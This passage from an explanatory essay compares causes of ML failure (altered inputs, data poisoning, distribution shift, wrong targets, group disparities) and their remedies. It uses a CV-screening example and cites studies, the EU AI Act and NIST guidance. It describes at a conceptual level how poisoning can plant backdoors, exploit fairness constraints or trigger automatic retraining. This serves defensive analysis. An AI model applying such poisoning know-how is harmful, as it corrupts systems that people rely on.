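(1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 19 to 1.

But among applications with the template, invitations already outnumber rejections by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The formula only restates the same data. If the template appeared on 50 per cent of the successful applications and 10 per cent of the others, the formula would give about 2.3 to 1, when the true ratio is 5 to 1.

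The paper is weak evidence that the problems are equivalent, although similar methods may still help with several of them. Its experiments seem to support the theory, since predicted and observed differences in worst-group accuracy agree within about one percentage point for six pairs of problems. But the reported difference between CelebA and a task of predicting people's incomes is 3.7 points, while the paper's own results for ordinary training are 47.2 and 71.2 per cent, a difference of 24 points. Mehta acknowledges that the theory assumes two possible labels and correctly identified groups. The theory also doesn't cover attacks.

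### Attackers react to the model

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) treats both an attacker and a changing job market as sources of bad distributions, even though the attacker looks for the model's weaknesses and the job market changes for reasons unrelated to the model.

This affects which model the firm should choose. If the share of foreign-trained applicants stays at 10 per cent, the balanced model makes 1.4 more errors per 100 applicants than the original. If the share rises to half, it makes 5 fewer. If all errors are equally serious, the firm should choose the balanced model only if it thinks the chance of that rise is above about 22 per cent. Preparing for the worst case regardless of its probability could lose a lot of accuracy, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that very wide allowed sets produce overly pessimistic models.

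Past frequencies are a much poorer guide to an adaptive attacker, who also doesn't have to stay within the allowed set.

Protecting a minority and resisting an attack sometimes require opposite decisions. Suppose the firm finds 100 training records that the model consistently gets wrong. They could come from a small group of honest applicants, or an attacker could have planted them. DRO would give the records more weight, while a common defence against poisoning would discard them as outliers. Hashimoto and colleagues say it is an open question whether one method can both protect unknown groups and resist planted records.

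### A wrong target is wrong everywhere

Every version of DRO above takes the labels as given. If the firm trains its model to predict the wrong thing, a change in the mix of applicants or small changes to their CVs won't reveal the mistake.

The model described earlier predicted supervisors' ratings perfectly but rejected four times as many good workers from group B as from group A. Its error in predicting ratings was zero for both groups, and therefore for every mix of them, so DRO would have no error to reduce. The same would be true of a hospital algorithm that predicted costs perfectly when doctors needed to know who was ill.

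The theory can describe wrong labels as another kind of distribution shift, but to solve the problem the developers still need outside information about which labels are wrong. In the example, the supervisors misjudged 250 of 2,000 people, so 12.5 per cent of the labels are wrong. The developers could allow for every distribution in which up to 12.5 per cent of the labels change. In the worst case, the changed labels are all ones the model had predicted correctly. This adds the same 12.5 percentage points to the error of any model that was right at least 12.5 per cent of the time, so the model that copied the supervisors perfectly still comes out best.

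### Which disparities are unfair?

The size of a group disparity doesn't show whether it is unjust. Few people would object if the screening model made more errors about applicants for accounting jobs than for sales jobs, but many would object to the same gap between men and women. The firm could also remove the gap between home-trained and foreign-trained applicants without helping anyone, by making the model wrong about 25 per cent of each group.

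Choosing the model with the lowest worst-group error is a moral position. Hashimoto and colleagues connect it to the philosopher John Rawls's view that a just society should do as well as possible for its worst-off group. They acknowledge the objection that this is extremely risk-averse, but don't try to settle the debate. They also call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination. Hiring seems to raise the same difficulty.

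Even people who agree that a model should treat two groups equally may disagree about what should be equal. Suppose half of the applicants whom employees recommend are suitable, but only a fifth of those who apply through a job site. The model finds 80 per cent of the suitable applicants from each source, and 80 per cent of its invitations from each source go to suitable people. For 1,000 applicants of each kind, the results are:

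| | Recommended | Job site |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants invited | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants invited | 100 | 40 |
| Share of invited applicants who are suitable | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants invited | 20% | 5% |

The same share of invitations goes to suitable applicants in both groups, and suitable applicants have the same chance of being invited. But an unsuitable applicant is four times as likely to be invited if an employee has recommended them. The firm could remove this difference by inviting 160 unsuitable people from the job site instead of 40, but then only half of its invitations to that group would go to suitable applicants.

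Alexandra Chouldechova expressed this conflict as an equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published in 2017. If p is the share of a group who are suitable, v is the share of invited people who are suitable, and t is the share of suitable people who get an invitation, the share of unsuitable people who get one must be

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t.

If two groups have the same v and t but different values of p, this result must differ too, unless the model invites only suitable people. In 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved something similar for risk scores. Three reasonable conditions for fairness can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same rate of the outcome. More data may improve predictions and reduce the conflict between these conditions, but someone still has to decide which condition matters most unless predictions become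 perfect or the rates become equal.

### Three diagnoses of face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) shows why people can draw different lessons from the same failure. It tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

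One diagnosis is that the programs had learned from too few dark faces. People with lighter skin made up about 80 and 86 per cent of two collections that researchers commonly used to test face analysis. The companies may have trained their programs on similarly skewed data, but Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't inspect the training data.

Another diagnosis is that the developers were responsible, because they chose the data and released the products. They need not have been prejudiced, and the error rates alone are no evidence that they were. A third diagnosis is inadequate testing. If darker-skinned women made up 5 per cent of a test set, an error rate of 34.7 per cent among them would add only about 1.7 percentage points to the average error rate. A company could easily overlook that unless it measured each group separately. All three diagnoses may be correct, since skewed data could cause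 the errors, developers could choose those data, and an average score could hide the errors.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In a 2019 report on 189 algorithms, it found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. Many algorithms developed in the United States produced far more false matches for Asian faces than for white ones, but some developed in Asia had no such gap. This suggests that training data matter, though NIST didn't examine the data and so couldn't prove it.

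Face recognition has become much more accurate since then. NIST still tests new algorithms as developers submit them, and it measures false matches separately by sex, age and region of birth, because an algorithm can recognise nearly everyone and still confuse people in some groups much more often than in others. When face recognition is used to unlock a phone, a false match lets in the wrong person. People in groups with more false matches therefore have less protection against impostors, so the same error rates measure both a disparity between groups and a weakness that an attacker can exploit.

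## Do the three causes need different remedies?

The three causes mostly need different remedies. Some remedies for one cause also help with another, but in several experiments a remedy made a different problem worse. More data, stronger defences and closer monitoring do not correct a badly chosen target. A firm that checks each remedy only against the problem it was meant to solve could make its model worse without noticing.

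### Adversarial training and the harder classes

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool with altered inputs, but some classes benefit much more than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once adversarially, with changes to each pixel value limited to 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so differences in class size can't explain the results.

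| Class | Error after ordinary training | Error after adversarial training | Error under attack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Under attack, the ordinary network misclassified every picture in these four classes, so adversarial training improved accuracy on all of them, though least on cats. On unaltered pictures, adversarial training lowered accuracy on all four and widened the gap between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points.

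Xu and colleagues explain this with a case in which one class varies more than the other. Suppose a model uses a single score to separate pictures of cars from pictures of cats, and the two are equally common. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Car scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and cat scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold with the fewest errors is about −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8 per cent of cars and 12.1 per cent of cats.

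Now suppose an attacker can move every score by 1 towards the other class, so that cars average −1 and cats average 1. The tightly packed car scores now cluster around the old threshold, so moving it towards the cats prevents more errors on cars than it causes on cats. The best threshold becomes about 0.24. On unaltered pictures, the error falls to 1.3 per cent for cars and rises to 18.9 per cent for cats.

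The researchers reduced the disparity but could not remove it. They gave more weight to the classes with the most errors and trained on larger alterations of those classes. The version that worked best under attack cut the worst class's error from 82.7 to 69.5 per cent on attacked pictures and from about 34 to 27 per cent on ordinary ones, but it raised the average error on ordinary pictures from 15.5 to 17.0 per cent. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a further improvement, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still calls the fairness of adversarially trained models unsatisfactory.

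Unequal protection for cats and cars isn't unfair to any group of people, but Xu and colleagues worry that a face recognition system could similarly give some ethnic groups less protection. They didn't test such a system. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives the worry some support, reporting that common attacks succeed more easily on some parts of widely used datasets than on others.

### Adversarial training and shortcuts

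Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on shortcuts, depending partly on how developers limit the attacker. The limits described so far cap the change to each feature separately. Researchers also use a shared budget that caps the sum of the squared changes at ε², so changing one feature leaves less for the others.

Suppose the screening model can use an applicant's skills, the college's CV template, or both, and the two features almost always agree in the archive. A weight of 1 on skills then predicts about as well as a weight of 0.5 on each. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can move the score by ε in either model. If he has a shared budget, he can move it by ε in the first model but by only

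ε × √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71ε

in the second. Adversarial training with a shared budget therefore favours the model that uses the template.

When the attacker can change each feature separately by up to ε, a shortcut is an advantage only if it varies on a larger scale. If the template feature took values three times as large, the model could rely on it with a weight of 1/3, and the attacker could move the score by only ε/3.

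*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) derives this for linear models and then tests image classifiers. It compares 20 adversarially trained networks, ten with a shared budget and ten with the other kind of limit, with two that had ordinary training. In one test, objects were pasted onto backgrounds from pictures of the same class, then onto random backgrounds. Nine of the ten shared-budget networks lost more accuracy on the random backgrounds than the ordinary networks did, compared with five of the ten others. One shared-budget network lost 18.9 per cent of its accuracy, while the ordinary network of the same design lost 9.7 per cent.

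The harm appeared only when the shortcut stopped working. The adversarially trained networks did about as well as their ordinary accuracy would suggest on photographs with added blur or noise, which leave the background as informative as before. They did worse than that on ObjectNet, which contains household objects photographed from odd angles and in unusual places. Moayeri and colleagues also tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that colour correlated with class. Strengthening this correlation made the networks more accurate under attack, as long as it also held in the test pictures.

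Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied when the conflict appears. They trained linear models on artificial data with one reliable feature and one shortcut, then tested them on data where the shortcut did not predict the answer. They varied how closely the shortcut matched the right answer in training and how easily a model could use each feature.

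When the shortcut matched the answer very often and was easier to read than the reliable feature, adversarial changes made the models worse on the new data, whether the changes had a separate limit on each feature or a shared budget. Changes with a separate limit on each feature usually made the models better when the match was only moderate. They could also help when the shortcut matched very often, if the reliable feature was easier to read. Changes with a shared budget gave no consistent benefit.

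These results fit the mixed record of Moayeri's networks with separate limits. But Wang and colleagues used artificial data, because it is hard to measure how easily a model can detect a feature in real data. The X-ray network probably belongs among the bad cases, since the hospital's mark was very easy to recognise and closely linked to pneumonia. Because that prediction relies on artificial data, a developer would have to check it by testing the trained network at a new hospital.

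### Fairness constraints and poisoned data

A fairness constraint is a condition added to training that limits how differently the model may treat two groups. It can increase an attacker's influence because it gives more weight to a small group's records.

Suppose the archive contains 50 suitable applicants from a small group, and the model rejects 10 per cent of suitable people from every group. An attacker adds 50 records that are labelled as suitable applicants from the small group but have hopeless CVs. The model now appears to reject 5 real applicants and 50 false ones, or 55 per cent of the group. An unconstrained model can keep rejecting the false records and lose little average accuracy. A constrained model has to accept hopeless CVs, reject many suitable people from other groups, or do some of both.

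Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested such attacks on models required to satisfy equalised odds. Under this condition, the model's error rate for suitable people must be the same in each group, and so must its error rate for unsuitable people. One of their datasets was COMPAS, a set of American criminal records used to predict reoffending, with black and white defendants as the groups. The attacker could add records equal to 10 per cent of the clean data. In the milder version of the attack, he could add only real records with their true labels.

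These are the results on COMPAS for the most damaging choices of real records:

| Largest gap allowed in training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap in error rates before | Gap in error rates after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 93.7% | 87.6% | 21 points | 26 points |
| 10 points | 94.0% | 80.6% | 11 points | 29 points |
| 1 point | 93.5% | 73.1% | 6 points | 37 points |
| None | 87.4% | 70.8% | 7 points | 53 points |

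The constrained models lost more accuracy than the unconstrained one and were also less fair on new data. The most effective attack mostly added records of black defendants with the rarer of the two labels. The clean training data contained only about 150 such defendants, and the attacker could add about 210 records.

The way the researchers prepared the data probably exaggerates the effect. They first removed the 40 per cent of COMPAS records that were hardest to classify, which raised accuracy from about 67 to 94 per cent, and then let the attacker choose from the removed records. A real archive would already contain many such cases. In a second dataset, on people's incomes, they removed only 10 per cent, and the damage followed the same pattern but was much smaller. When the attacker chose real records, the constrained models lost between 2.0 and 3.4 points of accuracy and the unconstrained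 model lost 0.3.

Later theoretical work found that the danger depends on the fairness condition. In 2021, Konstantinov and Lampert proved that an attacker could do severe damage under several such conditions when one group is small. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, showed that developers can avoid some of this damage by adding randomness. The model usually makes its normal decision but sometimes uses a weighted coin flip instead, so developers can satisfy the condition with a small adjustment rather than a very different model.

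If the attacker controls a share α of the training data, the worst loss of accuracy is of this order:

| Fairness condition | Order of the loss |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity (the same share of each group invited) | α |
| Equal opportunity (suitable people equally likely to be invited) | √α |
| Equalised odds | a constant |

Ignoring constant factors, an attacker who controls 1 per cent of the data could lower the accuracy of the firm's model by about 1 percentage point under demographic parity, which is no worse than without a fairness constraint. Under equal opportunity, the same attacker could lower it by about 10 points. Under equalised odds, the condition that Chang and colleagues tested, the loss can stay large even when the attacker controls only a small share of the data.

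Blum and colleagues also show why small groups are the weak point. If a group makes up a share r of the data, an attacker can change the proportion of its members who appear to get an invitation by at most

α / [(1 − α) × r + α].

With 1 per cent of the data, he could change that proportion by up to 2 points for half of all applicants, by 9 points for a tenth of them, and by 34 points for former soldiers, who make up one in fifty applicants. Honest mistakes in the records can have the same effect if most of them are in one small group.

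This is a reason to check a small group's records carefully before giving them more weight, particularly if outsiders can add to them. It doesn't justify dropping fairness constraints, since the unconstrained COMPAS model had a gap of 21 points before anyone attacked it.

An attacker may also want to make the model unfair. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists attacks on fairness as a separate type of poisoning. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes one that widened the disparity between groups in four kinds of model while overall performance held up. A security team that watched only average accuracy would miss the attack.

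The risk also exists when several organisations train one model together without sharing their records. *Fairis* (2026) cites an attack in which a participant raised the disparity by as much as 90 per cent, and an existing fairness method failed to contain it. *Fairis* proposes combining the participants' contributions in a way that limits an attacker's influence.

### Wider data

Collecting data from more places reduces mismatch, and it reduces group disparities if some groups were missing. But every new source is another chance for an attacker. Suppose each source has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing enough planted text to create a backdoor. With ten independent sources, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent. With a thousand, it is

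1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Souly and colleagues showed in experiments that extra clean data may not dilute the planted text. The firm can still use many sources, but it should record where each document came from so that it can remove a bad source and retrain.

If developers can't widen the data, they can train for the worst-off group instead, which seems to help with more than one problem. Mehta reports that this raised worst-group accuracy on all six of his datasets. For example, it rose from 71.2 to 78.9 per cent on predicting incomes and from 63.5 to 74.1 per cent on photographs with natural shifts in context.

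He also claims that developers can apply a method trained on one problem to another without further training. This is hard to believe as he describes it, because one of his examples moves from recognising blond hair in photographs to predicting income from census records, and a network built for photographs can't take census records as input.

### Monitoring

Monitoring is meant to catch data mismatch, but it can catch some attacks too. If 30 of this month's 1,000 CVs contained the same hidden sentence, a comparison with last month's would probably reveal it. A hidden sentence in a single CV would hardly change the monthly figures, and an unused backdoor wouldn't change the model's decisions.

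If the firm automatically retrains on recent applications whenever the alarm detects a change in them, an attacker can send enough unusual CVs to set off the alarm and get those CVs into the next model's training data. A person should therefore look at the new records before the firm trains on them.

Monitoring can't reveal a wrong target if it uses that target to measure success. Tracking invitations by group would show that the model that predicted supervisors' ratings invited 45 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, but it wouldn't show that the two groups were equally good.

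A fairness constraint wouldn't solve this problem either. Suppose the firm kept the same target but required equal invitation rates. The model had rejected 700 people in group B, 200 of whom are good workers, and the firm would have to invite 150 of those 700. The model can't tell which of them are good workers, because it predicts that all 700 would get poor ratings, so about 43 of the 150 extra invitations would go to good workers. The firm would still reject about 157 good workers from group B, compared with 50 from group A.

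### Remedies and causes compared

This table sets each remedy against the main causes. The last column is for group disparities, which can result from any of the causes.

| Remedy | Altered inputs | Poisoning | Data mismatch | Wrong target | Group disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Help | Help against small changes to training inputs | Help or harm, depending on the shortcut | No effect | Harm, between image classes |
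| Fairness constraint | No evidence | Harm under some conditions | No evidence | Little help | Help |
| Wider data | Some help | Harm if nobody checks the sources | Help | No effect | Help if groups were missing |
| Monitoring | Some help | Some help | Help | No effect | Help if it measures each group |
| Better target | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Help | Help |

Some entries have better support than others. The harms from adversarial training and fairness constraints were found in experiments. The entries for a wrong target mostly follow from the arithmetic of the supervisors' ratings. The harm from wider data is inferred from the poisoning experiments. "No evidence" means that the studies described here didn't test the combination, but it could still matter a great deal. None of the studies tested these remedies against prompt injection.

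### How law and standards divide the work

The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk, which places duties on both the company that develops it and the employer that uses it. Article 10 of the Act covers both group disparities and data mismatch. It requires developers to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

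Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. It also covers ordinary errors and faults. For systems that keep learning in use, it requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

No article deals specifically with wrong targets. The closest rule is in Article 10, which requires developers to examine their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Under that rule, the developers of the hospital algorithm would have had to write down that they were using cost to represent illness, and somebody might then have questioned it.

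Article 9, on risk management, does require developers to consider the combined effects of the Act's different requirements. A company that used adversarial training to satisfy Article 15 would therefore have good reason to check whether it had created a disparity that matters under Article 10.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems such as hiring software, but the EU postponed them with its Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

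In the United States, NIST covers attacks and bias in separate voluntary publications. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) classifies attacks, including altered inputs, poisoning and prompt injection, and defences against them. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (SP 1270, 2022) distinguishes systemic bias in institutions, statistical bias in data and models, and human bias in the people who build or use them.

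Separate publications on attacks (AI 100-2) and bias (SP 1270) make sense for specialists, and the two share an author, Apostol Vassilev. AI 100-2 also warns that making a system more robust to attack can make it less accurate and less fair. But data mismatch has no equivalent publication. SP 1270 covers the part of it that comes from unrepresentative data, while AI 100-2, as a taxonomy of attacks, does not cover changes that nobody caused maliciously, such as a change in next year's applicants.

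### Who can apply each remedy?

In most firms, no single team can apply all of these remedies, and each team needs something from the others:

| Remedy | Who can apply it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Machine learning engineers | Security staff's view of what an attacker could change |
| Fairness constraint | Machine learning engineers | A decision from managers and lawyers on what should be equal, and reliable records of group membership |
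| Wider data | Data engineers | Security checks on new sources |
| Monitoring | Data engineers and machine learning engineers | Correct labels for recent cases, from recruiters |
| Better target | Managers who know the job | Engineers' advice on what the records can show |

A firm that buys its model usually can't retrain it, so the supplier has to carry out adversarial training or change the target. But the supplier may never see the firm's applicants, so the firm has to test the model on them. If the contract doesn't specify who compares the results for different groups, perhaps nobody will.

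Problems can also start with a team that never touches the model. Leest and colleagues give the example of a company that uses one model to predict which customers will leave and another to choose offers for them. When business staff change the rule for which customers to contact, the second model receives data on a different kind of customer. Its engineers see the shift in their data, but a decision in another department caused it. The same could happen if the screening firm's personnel department decided to consider only people who could start within a month.

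Leest and colleagues propose sending each alarm to the team responsible for the part of the system where the change began. They divide the work among data engineers, machine learning engineers and business staff, with data scientists tracking changes in the outside world. This is a good start for handling faults and natural changes, but they don't mention a security team. An alarm caused by poisoned records would probably go to data engineers, who might repair the records without asking who had planted them.

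The side effects of remedies are especially easy to miss. Suppose the security team tests the screening model in March and the engineers add a fairness constraint in April. The March results no longer show how easily an attacker could poison the model, but the security team may not know that anything relevant has changed. The firm could catch such side effects by repeating the same tests after every change to the model, including tests of its accuracy for each group on recent applications, with and without an attack.

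Those tests would still not check whether the target is the right one. Engineers may assume that managers chose it to reflect what the firm wants, while managers assume that engineers chose it for technical reasons. The firm should make one person responsible for the target, preferably someone who knows the job well, and give that person the budget for an occasional work trial.
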